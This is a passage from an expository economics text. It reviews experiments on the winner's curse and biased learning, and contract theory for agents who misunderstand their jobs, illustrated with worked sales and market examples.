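Charness and Levin separated these explanations by removing the seller. They showed 100 cards, worth 0 to 99, on a screen to 388 students in Santa Barbara, then turned the cards face down and shuffled them. Each student named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the student paid the bid and received one and a half times the value; otherwise nothing happened. The arithmetic is the same as in the takeover game, but the student has nobody's behaviour to misread.

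Each student played 60 rounds, usually 30 in each of two versions. In one version the cards had only two values, which makes the problem much easier. If every card is worth 0 or 99, a bid of 50 buys the same cards as a bid of 0 and costs more. The only sensible bids are 0, which can't lose money, and 99, which gains 49.5 or loses 99 with equal probability. Charness and Levin also ran versions in which the lowest card was worth 20, because students might avoid a bid of zero out of boredom.

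| Card values | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Average bid | Share of best bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 0 | 37.5 | 29–39 | 8–40% |
| 20 to 119 | 40 | 62.5 | 63–68 | 2–3% |
| 0 or 99 | 0 | 0 | 36–60 | 30–59% |
| 20 or 119 | 20 | 20 | 52–55 | 49–58% |

The ranges cover groups that played the versions in different orders or received instructions with different amounts of detail. Students overbid in every version, so they make the mistake even when no other person is involved.

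The averages for cards worth 0 to 99 are close to the fully cursed bid only because they include many bids of zero. Without those, the average bid in each group was roughly 41 to 49, higher than any degree of cursedness allows. Eyster and Rabin could reply that people know a higher bid is more likely to succeed but don't think through why, which could happen with cards as easily as with sellers. Spiegler's causal diagrams already allow for this, because a missing arrow doesn't have to involve anyone's beliefs about other people.

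The two-value versions count against both ideas, because neither explains why many students bid 99. A fully cursed bidder thinks any card is worth 74.25 on average, so paying 99 looks like a bad deal and the best bid is 0. In level-k models, a level-1 buyer bids as little as possible if the level-0 seller accepts every bid with the same probability, as Charness and Levin assume. If the level-0 seller instead asks a random price, a level-1 buyer bids about 37, but few students bid anything between 0 and 99.

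To test whether the students who bid 99 just enjoyed gambling, Charness and Levin gave 86 other people a single choice among four gambles on a coin toss, which matched four possible bids in the two-value versions. One gamble was to gain $4.95 or lose $9.90. When people could see the gambles laid out this way, 80 per cent chose the equivalent of the best bid, which suggests that many of the bidders hadn't realised what a bid of 99 amounted to. The comparison isn't perfect, because the people choosing gambles also had only four options and chose only once.

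### Learning from a biased record

Students in the card game knew the value of every card in advance, but outside the laboratory people often have to learn such values from their own past choices. Esponda and Vespa's *Endogenous sample selection* (2018) reports an experiment on this problem with 134 subjects at New York University.

In each of 100 rounds, each subject recommended either a risky project, which paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad, or a safe one, which paid a known amount between 1.25 and 4.75. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided. The subjects didn't know that the risky project was good only a quarter of the time. They saw the computers' recommendations after each round, but learned whether the risky project was good only if the majority had chosen it.

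For one group, the computers' recommendations were random. For the other, the computers always recommended the risky project when it was good and recommended it a third of the time when it was bad. A subject's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and in the second group they disagreed only when the risky project was bad. Subjects in that group should therefore always recommend the safe project.

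Suppose a subject who just counts successes recommends the risky project half the time. The majority then chooses every good project and a third of the bad ones. Since bad projects are three times as common, half of the risky projects that go ahead are good, and the subject concludes that a risky project has even odds of being good. Such a project would be worth 3 on average, so a risk-neutral subject recommends it whenever the safe one pays less than 3, which is about half the time. The belief and the behaviour therefore support each other, as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

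The table shows the safe payoff below which the subject prefers the risky project. The observed averages cover the roughly 80 per cent of subjects whose threshold stayed constant over the last ten rounds.

| | Random computers | Informed computers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the subject allows for selection | 2 | 1 |
| Prediction if the subject counts successes | 2 | 3 |
| Observed average | 1.90 | 2.29 |

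The predictions assume risk neutrality, and risk aversion would lower most of them. But only subjects who count successes should choose a higher threshold when the computers are informed, and the subjects did choose a higher one. Esponda and Vespa asked these subjects how often the risky project was good when their own vote had been decisive. The average answer was 45 per cent, but the true figure was zero. Only three subjects correctly explained the best strategy in their written reports.

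The results favour Esponda's behavioural equilibrium, in which people learn only from what they have chosen. Learning this way made the buyer too pessimistic in the price-naming game, but it makes subjects too optimistic here because the computers keep them from seeing many bad projects. The model still overstates the mistake, even after an adjustment for risk aversion. Subjects reacted more strongly to rounds in which their vote had been decisive, and Esponda and Vespa estimate that the median subject gave those rounds four to five times as much weight as other rounds. The extra weight reduced the mistake only a little, because decisive rounds made up about a third of all rounds.

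The mistake cost subjects little, since a risk-neutral subject who counted successes would still earn about 94 per cent of the maximum. But low stakes alone probably don't explain it, because subjects with random computers had similarly weak incentives and chose well.

### Senders who stay silent

According to the unravelling argument, a seller who could prove quality for free but stays silent must have something to hide. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game. A sender has private information and may disclose it to a receiver, who then chooses an action.

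Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender disclosed nothing. Their actions matched the beliefs they reported, so their mistake was not just carelessness in acting on those beliefs. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to their predictions.

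A fully cursed receiver would treat a silent sender as average, and a rational one would assume the worst. Partial cursedness could explain why receivers are suspicious but not suspicious enough, and so could a population in which many people reason only one or two steps ahead. Cursed equilibrium explains the senders' accuracy more easily than level-k models do, because level-k models don't require people to predict others correctly.

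### Films that critics don't see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but they sometimes withhold one they expect critics to dislike. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics, who later gave those films an average score of about 30 out of 100.

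Films that studios withheld from critics earned about 20 to 30 per cent more in the United States than films of similar quality that critics had seen. If audiences had treated the missing reviews as bad news, withholding the films would have gained the studios nothing. An earlier paper on the same practice, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), put the difference at 10 to 30 per cent.

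Two other patterns suggest that audiences expected better films. Viewers rated withheld films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than comparable films that critics had reviewed. The revenue advantage was smaller abroad, particularly in Mexico, where films tended to open after American reviews had appeared.

Brown and colleagues explain this with a cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k in which people think others are a mixture of all the lower levels. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A level-0 filmgoer assumes that a withheld film is average and rates it 50. A level-1 filmgoer expects studios to withhold everything below 50, and so rates a withheld film 25. A level-2 filmgoer who thinks levels 0 and 1 are equally common expects studios to withhold films below 37.5, and rates them about 19. In equilibrium the rating would fall to zero. The hierarchy model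 fitted the data better than an equilibrium model, and the filmgoers' estimated depth of reasoning was close to laboratory estimates.

This evidence is weaker than the experiments because studios chose which films to withhold. They may have picked those with some appeal that the data don't record, such as an excellent trailer. Brown and colleagues doubt the trailer explanation because heavy marketing was associated with lower revenue for withheld films. The advantage was also concentrated in 2006–2009. In the previous six years, it was too small to distinguish from zero, though the data for those years include few withheld films.

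Inattention could also explain the results. Brown and colleagues concede that many filmgoers probably don't know whether critics have seen a film. Someone who doesn't notice that the reviews are missing may expect an average film without having reasoned badly.

### What experience repairs

Practice reduced the simplest errors in the card game. When cards were worth 0 or 99, the share of bids that made no sense, such as 50, fell from 17 per cent in the first ten rounds to 4 per cent in the last ten. Overbidding hardly changed. Students tended to raise their bids after failing to buy a card and lower them after buying one, even at a profit, so the changes largely cancelled out.

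Playing an easier version first helped more. Students who had already played with two values were 13 to 15 percentage points more likely to bid zero when they moved on to cards worth 0 to 99. Detailed instructions with worked examples added 18 or 19 points. But when cards were worth 20 to 119 and the best bid was 40, students given the same kind of instructions overbid slightly more often, 88 per cent of the time instead of 83. Some students may have learned from the examples to be wary of bidding, but not how to work out a good bid.

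Evidence on whether experience protects professionals from the winner's curse is mixed. Charness and Levin cite Glenn Harrison and John List's finding that experienced bidders mostly avoid the curse in familiar roles but often suffer from it in unfamiliar ones. In *Acquisition experience and the winner's curse in corporate acquisitions*, Arroyabe and Hussinger found that experience of earlier acquisitions doesn't prevent companies from overpaying in real takeovers.

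Whether feedback helps probably depends on what it reveals. A receiver who repeatedly learns what silent senders were hiding can see that silence means bad news. Esponda and Vespa's subjects never learned whether rejected projects would have been good, and the rounds that could have corrected their mistake looked much like the others. Almost none solved the problem, even though they got more feedback than most experimental subjects do. Nearly half of subjects solved it in some earlier experiments that told them the odds.

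People may also give too much weight to recent events. Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Peysakhovich ran an experiment on trade with hidden quality. Esponda and Vespa report that learning models with a bias towards recent outcomes fitted its results better than Nash, cursed or behavioural equilibrium. Subjects responded especially strongly to extreme results in the previous round. All three equilibrium models assume that behaviour has settled, so they may not describe people who are still reacting to their last gain or loss.

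### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation implies a way to remove the mistake, and experimenters have tried something close to all three.

| Explanation | What should remove the mistake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading other people | Taking other people out of the task | Students still overbid for cards |
| Failure of contingent thinking | Spelling out what each choice leads to | 80 per cent chose the equivalent of the best bid |
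| Inattention | Making the overlooked fact hard to miss | Many receivers still trusted silent senders too much |

Difficulty with contingent thinking is the best-supported explanation, but the others still have some support. The experiments that removed the seller showed that people can make the mistake without misreading anyone, but they didn't show that people read others well. Koch and Penczynski concluded from a study of auctions that models need to relax two assumptions: that bidders hold consistent beliefs about each other, and that they correctly work out what winning would imply. Attention also matters, since Esponda and Vespa's subjects did better when they gave more weight to the informative rounds. A later section describes an experiment with receivers who don't know that the sender has anything to disclose.

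One result fits none of the three neatly. The game in Chlaß's *On Individual Cursedness* rules out both wrong beliefs about others and trouble with future events, yet the winner's curse was essentially unchanged. Chlaß traces its size to differences in personality. If that holds up, it would support Eyster and Rabin's idea that each person has a fairly stable degree of cursedness, but undermine their account of its cause.

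## Hidden action when the agent misunderstands the job

The experiments in the last section showed that people often fail to work out the consequences of a choice they haven't made. An employee deciding how hard to work has the same difficulty, because they have to compare working with shirking, which they may never have tried.

A change to the earlier hidden-action example shows how such mistakes affect a contract. The salesperson's chance of winning the order is still 0.8 with effort and 0.4 without. Suppose the salesperson holds one mistaken belief, and the firm knows both the true odds and the mistake. The table shows the firm's cheapest contract that gets the salesperson to make the effort.

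| Salesperson's belief | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Average wage | Salesperson's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.25 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Never thinks of shirking | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Puts success without effort at 0.2 | 11.11 | 2.78 | 9.44 | 2 |
| Puts success with effort at 0.9 | 10.24 | 1.44 | 8.48 | 1.8 |

Each of these mistakes saves the firm money, but only overestimating what effort achieves leaves the salesperson with less than the utility of 2 they would get from another job. Other mistakes cost the firm money. For example, if the salesperson thought the chance of success without effort was 0.5, effort would seem less worthwhile, and the average wage would rise to 10.78.

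### Agents who never think of shirking

A salesperson who works hard out of habit, and has never thought of doing otherwise, will work hard for a flat wage of 9. The incentive constraint disappears because the salesperson has no alternative in mind. The firm earns 11, the same as if it could see the effort, so there is no agency cost.

*Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) presents a general model of such agents. An unaware agent supplies a default effort that comes from habit or upbringing and doesn't respond to pay. If the contract specifies an effort level, the agent realises that effort is a choice and begins to weigh its costs and benefits. The principal can therefore gain by leaving the contract vague. If both parties understood the job, vagueness would make no difference, because the agent could work out the best effort from the pay terms alone.

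The principal does best to stay vague if the agent's default effort is close enough to the level the principal would require if effort were visible. If the agent is far too lazy or far too diligent, the principal does better to explain the job and pay for results. Too much diligence is a problem because the wage has to compensate the agent for the extra effort, even if the agent makes it without thinking. Von Thadden and Zhao mention managers with an engineering background who perfect products beyond what customers want. In one of their numerical examples, the principal stays vague for any default effort between 0.18 and 0.64, while the best incentive contract would produce an effort of only 0.23.

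The principal's problem is harder if some agents think of shirking and the principal can't tell which. A salesperson who thinks of it will take the flat wage of 9 and do nothing, leaving the firm an average profit of 10 − 9 = 1. If a share λ of salespeople are aware that they could shirk, the flat wage earns the firm 11 − 10λ on average. The incentive contract earns 10 from everyone, so the flat wage is better only if fewer than one in ten are aware.

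The firm can do slightly better with a menu. Let d be the gap between an unaware salesperson's utility from pay after success and after failure. Their contract then costs 9 + 0.16d², where the second term pays for the risk. An aware salesperson who took this contract and did nothing would get a utility of 3 − 0.4d. The firm can give them the same utility more cheaply with a flat wage of (3 − 0.4d)², so its average profit is:

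(1 − λ)(11 − 0.16d²) + λ[10 − (3 − 0.4d)²]

This is highest when d = 7.5λ. If 5 per cent of salespeople are aware, the firm offers a choice between a flat wage of 8.12 and a contract that pays 9.46 after success and 7.29 after failure. Unaware salespeople choose the second contract and work, while aware ones take the flat wage and don't work. The firm can't get the aware ones to work by offering a larger bonus, because the unaware would choose that contract too.

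As the share of aware salespeople grows, the firm exposes unaware salespeople to more risk so that their contract is less attractive to aware ones, whose rent falls. Von Thadden and Zhao prove this for their two-outcome model. In the sales example, the menu stops being worthwhile when one salesperson in nine is aware, and the firm then offers everyone the ordinary incentive contract. It still has no reason to explain the job, because unaware salespeople already make the effort it wants. If the default effort differs from what incentive pay would produce, the principal usually explains the job to everyone once the aware share passes a certain threshold.

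Unawareness can therefore persist where it is common and disappear where it is rare. Von Thadden and Zhao suggest that the financial industry passed such a tipping point in the late 1980s and 1990s, when performance pay spread, but they don't test this interpretation.

They also argue that a government would do no good by informing agents whom the principal prefers to keep unaware. The principal would lose money, aware agents would lose their rent, and unaware agents would be no better off. But this argument depends on fully informed agents earning no rent. In the earlier version of the sales job with limited liability and no risk aversion, an informed salesperson keeps a rent of 1, whereas the firm could pay an unaware one just enough to cover the cost of effort. The unaware salesperson would therefore gain from learning the truth. Ostrizek (2014), in *Essays on contract theory with unawareness*,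 likewise finds that limited liability changes the results qualitatively. He adds that competition between principals can reduce efficiency, because it makes productive unaware agents aware too often.

### Agents who exaggerate the cost of idleness

Now suppose the salesperson has thought of shirking but believes it would cut the chance of success to 0.2, when the true figure is 0.4. The participation constraint doesn't change, but the incentive constraint becomes:

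0.8g + 0.2b − 1 ≥ 0.2g + 0.8b, which simplifies to g − b ≥ 1.67

Again, g and b are the utilities from pay after success and failure. The smaller gap between them exposes the salesperson to less risk, so the agency cost falls from 1 to 0.44. The salesperson is right about the odds of success when working, so they get the utility of 2 that they expected. They don't know that idling would give them 2.33.

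In *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, Schumacher and Thysen (2022) explain how someone with plenty of experience might hold such a belief. They use the causal graphs described earlier, in which a person fits an incomplete picture of cause and effect to true data. Their main example is a marketer who makes cold calls, which inform customers about a product but damage the firm's reputation. Sales depend on both customers' knowledge of the product and the firm's reputation, but the marketer never thinks about reputation.

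In the sales example, suppose the marketer's usual calls produce a sale with probability 0.8. If she stopped calling, customers would know less, which by itself would cut the probability to 0.2. But the firm's reputation would also recover, raising the probability to 0.4. The marketer has seen how information affects sales only while her calls were hurting the firm's reputation, so she expects the probability to be 0.2 if she stops.

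Her experience gives her no reason to doubt this, because her predictions about her usual action are correct. Schumacher and Thysen show more generally that an agent correctly predicts the overall distribution of results if the agent's graph is "perfect", meaning that the agent takes account of any link between two factors that both influence a third. The principal can't push such an agent's true utility below that of the outside option, but may still profit from the agent's mistaken idea of what a change in behaviour would do. If the omitted effect were favourable, the marketer would underrate the calls and the principal would have to pay more.

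Whether an omission matters can also depend on the job. Suppose other employees make the cold calls, and the marketer only writes informative advertisements. She can ignore the calls and the firm's reputation and still judge her own work correctly, because it affects sales only through what customers know. If she becomes head of marketing, her effort also motivates the callers. She sees the benefit of better-informed customers but misses the damage to reputation, so she overestimates the value of her effort. She makes this mistake even if she knows the callers exist, as long as she ignores reputation.

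These beliefs also affect what pay should depend on. In the earlier example, a manager's report of "busy" or "idle" made effort cheaper to induce because it was correct 60 per cent of the time. If the salesperson thought the manager said "busy" 60 per cent of the time regardless of effort, the report would not affect their behaviour, and the firm would be better off ignoring it. In Schumacher and Thysen's version of the informativeness principle, a signal is useful only if the agent believes it reveals something about effort that the outcome does not. This result holds only if the agent has correct beliefs about how often the outcome and signal occur together. Otherwise the principal may use the signal to bet against the agent.

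Schumacher and Thysen use this to explain why many chief executives earn more when the whole economy does well. Under the standard principle, a company should filter out such luck by comparing its results with its rivals'. But an executive who overlooks the economy sees the rivals' results as a noisy reflection of their own company's success. To this executive, pay based on the comparison just adds risk, and the company would have to compensate them for it. A common alternative explanation is that executives influence the boards that set their pay. Schumacher and Thysen object that this doesn't explain why the contracts expose executives to unnecessary risk. Their own explanation needs evidence about what executives believe, since pay contracts alone can't show whether they overlook the economy.

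*Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (Li and Oikonomou, 2024) studies an agent who learns with a wrong model. The paper proves that an agent with two possible actions eventually takes each with a stable frequency, and that these frequencies form a Berk–Nash equilibrium. With three or more actions, the frequencies may never settle. The paper also shows that even a slight error in the agent's beliefs can greatly reduce the profit from the principal's best contract.

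### Agents who expect too much success

Suppose instead that the salesperson correctly puts the chance of success without effort at 0.4 but thinks effort raises it to 0.9. The firm needs a utility gap of only 2, and the salesperson accepts a contract that gives them utilities of 3.2 after success and 1.2 after failure, because 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 − 1 = 2. Their true expected utility is 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 − 1 = 1.8. The firm earns 11.52, more than it could earn from a well-informed salesperson whose effort it could see.

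In economics, a contract exploits an agent if it gives the agent a lower true expected utility than the outside option would. Schumacher and Thysen describe such exploitation as typical in models of overconfident agents, where the principal pays more after good outcomes and much less after bad ones. The agent puts too little weight on the bad outcomes and so asks for too little compensation.

*Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* (2023) defines an overconfident agent as one who overestimates their ability to influence output, and treats optimism as a separate trait. In the sales example, a salesperson who puts the chances at 0.8 with effort and 0.2 without is overconfident, because they think effort adds 0.6 when it adds 0.4. This makes them easier to motivate, but the firm can't exploit them. A salesperson who puts the chances at 0.9 and 0.5 is right about the effect of effort but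 too optimistic about the result. The firm exploits that optimism by paying this person 8.56 on average, and their true utility is 1.75.

Experience should correct this optimism. After 100 attempts, a salesperson who expected 90 orders would have about 80. If the true chance of success were 0.9, they would get 80 or fewer only about once in 500 times. Optimism is therefore more likely to affect contracts for rare or one-off jobs, or contracts with people who blame bad results on luck. Experience doesn't correct someone who overestimates how much idling lowers the chance of success, because they never see what happens when they idle.

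### Outcomes the agent has not imagined

An agent can also be too optimistic because they have never thought of a particular bad outcome. In *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, Auster (2012) considers a firm that knows one of its products might harm consumers and have to be recalled. The firm hires a manager whose hard work would make a recall less likely, but who is unaware that one could happen. The firm can mention the possibility of a recall in the contract or leave it out.

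If the contract doesn't mention a recall, the firm can arrange to pay the manager the minimum when one happens. The manager doesn't take this into account, so leaving recalls out of the contract makes the manager cheaper to hire. But a recall is also evidence of poor effort, and a manager who knows one could happen will work to avoid the penalty. The firm has to weigh the cheaper hiring against the better incentives it would get by mentioning recalls.

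Suppose the salesperson's job also carries a risk of a recall, independent of whether they win the order. The probability of a recall is 0.01 with effort and 0.1 without. If the firm doesn't mention the recall, it can offer the usual 12.25 after success and 1 after failure, and pay nothing after a recall, for an average pay of 9.9. If it does mention the recall, the best contract pays 11.79 after success, 2 after failure and nothing after a recall, for an average of 9.74. Both contracts pay nothing after a recall, but this motivates the salesperson only if they know a recall can happen.

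Now suppose the probability of a recall is 0.1 even with effort. If the firm doesn't mention recalls, the average wage falls to 9 and the salesperson's true utility falls to 1.7. A salesperson who knew about recalls would cost the firm more than 9 under any contract, because they would need compensation for risk, so the firm stays silent. Auster proves that the principal gains by revealing an event if its probability under high effort is low enough compared with its probability under low effort. If the principal could see effort, it would have no reason to reveal anything.

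Competition protects the agent in Auster's model. Once rival principals have bid away most of their profit, one of them can win the agent by revealing another event and offering a better contract. If the agent doesn't question the contracts, the agent learns everything in the only symmetric equilibrium. Ostrizek finds that competition can make agents aware too often, but those agents are unaware of their own options, and awareness makes them harder to motivate.

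### Misjudging each other's awareness

In the examples so far, the principal knows exactly what the agent has failed to consider, or at least how common the mistake is. This seems unrealistic, since it is hard to find out whether someone has thought of shirking without bringing it up. Zhao (2008), in *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, allows either party to be unaware of some of their own or the other's actions, and allows the principal to be wrong about what the agent is aware of. Either party may then be surprised after signing the contract.

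In the sales example, a firm that wrongly thinks the salesperson has never considered shirking pays a flat 9 and earns 1 instead of 10. If it wrongly thinks the salesperson has considered shirking, it pays for unnecessary incentives and earns 10 instead of 11. The first mistake costs nine times as much, so the firm should offer the flat wage only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the salesperson has never considered shirking.

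Zhao also shows that awareness isn't always valuable to the party who has it. In the sales example, an aware salesperson gains from the flat wage only while the firm thinks they are unaware. Once the firm knows they are aware, it switches to the incentive contract, and the salesperson's utility falls back to 2.

### Whether a strange contract gives the game away

One objection is that an agent could discover their mistake by asking why the principal offered a particular contract. Emel Filiz-Ozbay proposed a test for this. A contract is "justifiable" if, given what the agent believes, it looks like the principal's best option.

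Some of the contracts above make sense to the agent. A flat wage of 9 makes sense to someone who has never thought of shirking. The marketer's contract makes sense to her because it is the cheapest one that would motivate someone with her beliefs. Schumacher and Thysen prove that this is true whenever the agent has correct beliefs about the overall distribution of results, at least if the agent doesn't question why the principal wants a particular action. In Auster's model, the contract makes sense to the agent if the agent thinks that it leaves the principal a profit and that high effort is worth paying for.

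An unaware salesperson can't see why the firm would offer a menu, with a choice between a flat wage and a slightly risky one. Von Thadden and Zhao consider what happens if being puzzled leads some unaware agents to think harder. If a share δ of them work out the truth, the share of agents who are aware rises from λ to λ + (1 − λ)δ, and the menu becomes less profitable. The firm may then prefer to offer a single vague contract or to explain the job to everyone.

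A contract for an over-optimistic agent can also look odd. Suppose effort cost the salesperson 0.5 instead of 1, and they still put the chance of success at 0.9 with effort and 0.4 without. A utility gap of 1 between success and failure would be enough to motivate them, but the firm would choose a gap of 1.47. The firm expects to gain from the larger gap because it knows failure, when it pays less, is more likely than the salesperson thinks. A salesperson who did the calculation would wonder why the bonus was so large.

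Even then, an odd offer may just be a mistake. *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (Chen and Zhao, 2013) studies an agent who can't tell whether a surprisingly generous contract is a mistake or a trap. In the paper's example, a university offers an academic either a standard post with campus housing or a specially arranged post. The academic doesn't realise that the university can withdraw the housing from the special post.

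| | Academic's payoff | University's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Standard post | 1 | 1 |
| Special post with housing | 2 | 0 |
| Special post without housing | 0 | 2 |

The academic could also get 1 by going elsewhere. A naive academic accepts the special post expecting 2, but gets 0. A more careful academic notices that the university seems to be giving up 1 for no reason. If she thinks the offer is a trap with probability ρ and a mistake otherwise, she expects 2(1 − ρ) from it, so she accepts if ρ is at most one half.

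Now suppose the academic can investigate before signing. She can find a trap, if there is one, with probability c at a cost of c²/2. Her best choice is c = ρ. She is now willing to consider the special post at higher values of ρ, up to about 0.586, because she may find the trap in time. But her ability to investigate also makes setting a trap riskier for the university. If losing her would give the university a payoff of −1, it tries the trap only if ρ is at most one third.

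Agents' suspicion therefore limits what a principal can do, but it does so least where people expect traps to be rare. To be suspicious, an agent must also know the principal's interests well enough to see that an offer is odd. The academic in this example understands everything about the university's position except that it can withdraw the housing.

### Evidence from Indian textile firms

Direct evidence on such contracts is scarce, but a field experiment in India shows that experienced managers can overlook profitable ways of doing their jobs. For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms and compared them with other plants. The study covered 17 firms and ran from 2008 to 2011, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*.

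Productivity at the plants that received consulting rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years their firms opened more plants. According to Innovation Growth Lab's record of the trial, defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consulting cost $75,000 per plant at a reduced rate.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that firms hadn't adopted these practices mainly because they lacked information. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Does Management Matter?* reports that firms were often unaware that the practices existed and didn't appreciate how they could improve performance. In the terms used above, some managers hadn't thought of an action, and others had misjudged its effect on the odds. Competition hadn't driven the badly managed firms out of business, apparently because limits on managers'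 time kept better firms from expanding.

Schumacher and Thysen cite the study as an example of a causal chain missing from a manager's understanding of the job. Better inventory control reduces the time workers spend on materials they don't need, which raises productivity. A manager who doesn't see this connection has no reason to improve inventory control. The experiment supports their assumption that such mistakes persist despite experience. It doesn't test their predictions about pay, because the researchers changed what firms knew, not how firms paid their managers.

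The results also raise doubts about how easily a principal can make an agent aware. Von Thadden and Zhao assume in their main model that an agent who reads about effort in a contract immediately understands it, though they note that explaining a job may require costly training. In the Indian study, the comparison plants received a diagnosis of their problems but no help fixing them. According to Innovation Growth Lab, firms that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and formal monitoring.

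## Hidden information when one side draws the wrong inference

The agents in the last section misjudged their own jobs. When information is hidden, one party can also misjudge the other. A buyer may not ask why a seller is willing to sell, or a principal may write a contract without ever having considered the kind of agent who reads it.

### A market with some naive buyers

Suppose an item is worth either 0 or 1 to its seller, with equal probability, and 1.5 times as much to a buyer. Only the seller knows whether it is good or worthless. Some buyers are rational. The others are naive ("fully cursed" in the earlier terms) and expect the item to be worth 0.75 to them whatever price the seller asks.

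If every buyer is rational, nobody trades. The seller of a good item won't take less than 1, but at that price the sellers of worthless items would want to sell too, so the average item would be worth only 0.75 to a buyer.

If every buyer is naive, buyers will pay up to 0.75, and only the sellers of worthless items accept. These trades transfer money from buyers to sellers but produce no total gain, because the items are worthless to both sides.

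Murooka and Yamashita (2025), in *Optimal Trade Mechanisms with Adverse Selection and Inferential Naïvety*, show that a mixture of rational and naive buyers can do better than either kind alone. Suppose 40 per cent of buyers are rational, and the rules of the market let a seller ask for either 0.75 or 1. The buyer then accepts or refuses. Everyone's best choice, given their beliefs, is as follows:

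- The seller of a good item asks for 1, because selling at 0.75 would mean a loss.
- The seller of a worthless item asks for 0.75 and sells to the 60 per cent of buyers who are naive, which brings in 0.45 on average. Asking for 1 would bring in only 0.4, because only rational buyers pay that price.
- Naive buyers pay 0.75 and refuse to pay 1.
- Rational buyers pay 1 and refuse to pay 0.75, because they can tell that the cheaper items are worthless.

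A good item meets a rational buyer with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and each such sale creates a gain of 0.5, so the expected surplus is 0.1. A naive buyer pays 0.75 for a worthless item half the time, losing 0.375 on average. These losses make the trades with rational buyers possible. Because naive buyers pay for worthless items, the sellers of those items have no reason to ask for 1, so rational buyers can trust that an item priced at 1 is good.

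If more than three in seven buyers were rational, the seller of a worthless item would do better by asking for 1. The rules can remove this temptation by allowing only some sales at that price. When 60 per cent of buyers are rational, half of those sales can go through.

| Share of rational buyers | Total gain | Rational buyer's average gain | Naive buyer's average loss | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
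| 0% | 0 | – | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| 60% | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Teaching naive buyers to draw the right inference therefore helps those who learn. It also raises the total gain until three in seven buyers are rational, but beyond that point it lowers the total and hurts buyers who were already rational. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of taking two values, more education always lowers the total gain at this multiple of 1.5. Naive buyers in that market buy some items worth having, and each additional rational buyer draws the better ones away from them. These totals count a seller's gain as fully offsetting a buyer's loss, so a lower total is a weak argument for leaving buyers naive.

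Nobody in the two-value market has much reason to correct buyers' mistaken inference. Sellers of worthless items would lose customers, and sellers of good items break even either way. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, report a similar pattern in research on hidden fees, where firms often gain little by educating consumers and may gain from confusing them.

### Trade or protection

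In the market with 40 per cent rational buyers, the rational buyers gain 0.1 in total and the naive ones lose 0.225, so no transfer between buyers could leave both groups unharmed. Yamashita and Murooka (2022), in *Adverse selection and bounded rationality*, prove that if there would be no trade when all buyers are rational, any trade that does occur makes buyers lose on average, whatever kind of mistake they make.

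The two-value market shows why:

1. Let q be the probability that a good item sells. Its seller needs at least 1 for it, and so must receive at least q on average.
2. The seller of a worthless item could imitate the seller of a good one, and so must also receive at least q.
3. Buyers therefore pay at least q on average, whichever item is for sale.
4. In return, they get something worth 1.5 with probability q, but only in the half of cases where the item is good. This is worth 0.75q on average.

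Buyers lose at least 0.25q in total. With 40 per cent rational buyers, q is 0.4, so the loss must be at least 0.1, and in the market above it is 0.125. This bound follows from the sellers' incentives alone, so it applies to buyers whatever their reason for accepting, whether they are cursed, level-1 or tossing a coin.

The theorem still holds if sellers are taxed to compensate buyers. A tax on every seller would drive out the sellers of good items, who only break even. A heavy tax on cheap items would lead their sellers to ask for 1 instead.

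A regulator can still reduce naive buyers' losses by capping prices. In the market with 40 per cent rational buyers, suppose it caps the price of the cheaper items at p. Their sellers then receive 0.6p on average, compared with 0.4 if they asked for 1, so they behave as before if p is at least two-thirds. Lowering the price from 0.75 to two-thirds reduces the naive buyer's average loss from 0.375 to 0.333 and leaves the total gain at 0.1.

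Further protection reduces trade. With a cap of 0.5, only three-quarters of the sales at a price of 1 can go through. The naive buyer's loss falls to 0.25, but the total gain falls to 0.075. With a cap of 0, buyers lose nothing, but no good item sells.

Murooka and Yamashita see this as a reason for rules that moderately limit buyers' losses. They mention a European Union directive against consumer contract terms that cause "a significant imbalance", and a Japanese law that voids cancellation penalties above the trader's average damages. Judging by their model, such limits may do little harm up to a point, but finding that point requires knowing how many buyers are naive.

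The theorem covers only markets where hidden information would stop rational buyers from trading. In many consumer markets rational buyers would trade, and naive buyers may then be harmed less. In the simplest model that Heidhues and Kőszegi describe, consumers overlook a fee, but competition protects them. Suppose a bank account costs 10 to run and customers overlook 6 in charges. Competing banks would cut the visible fee to 4, so customers would still pay 10 in total. Sellers of worthless items can't return their gains to buyers in the same way, because they would then prefer to pass their items off as good.

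### Whether sellers really see what buyers miss

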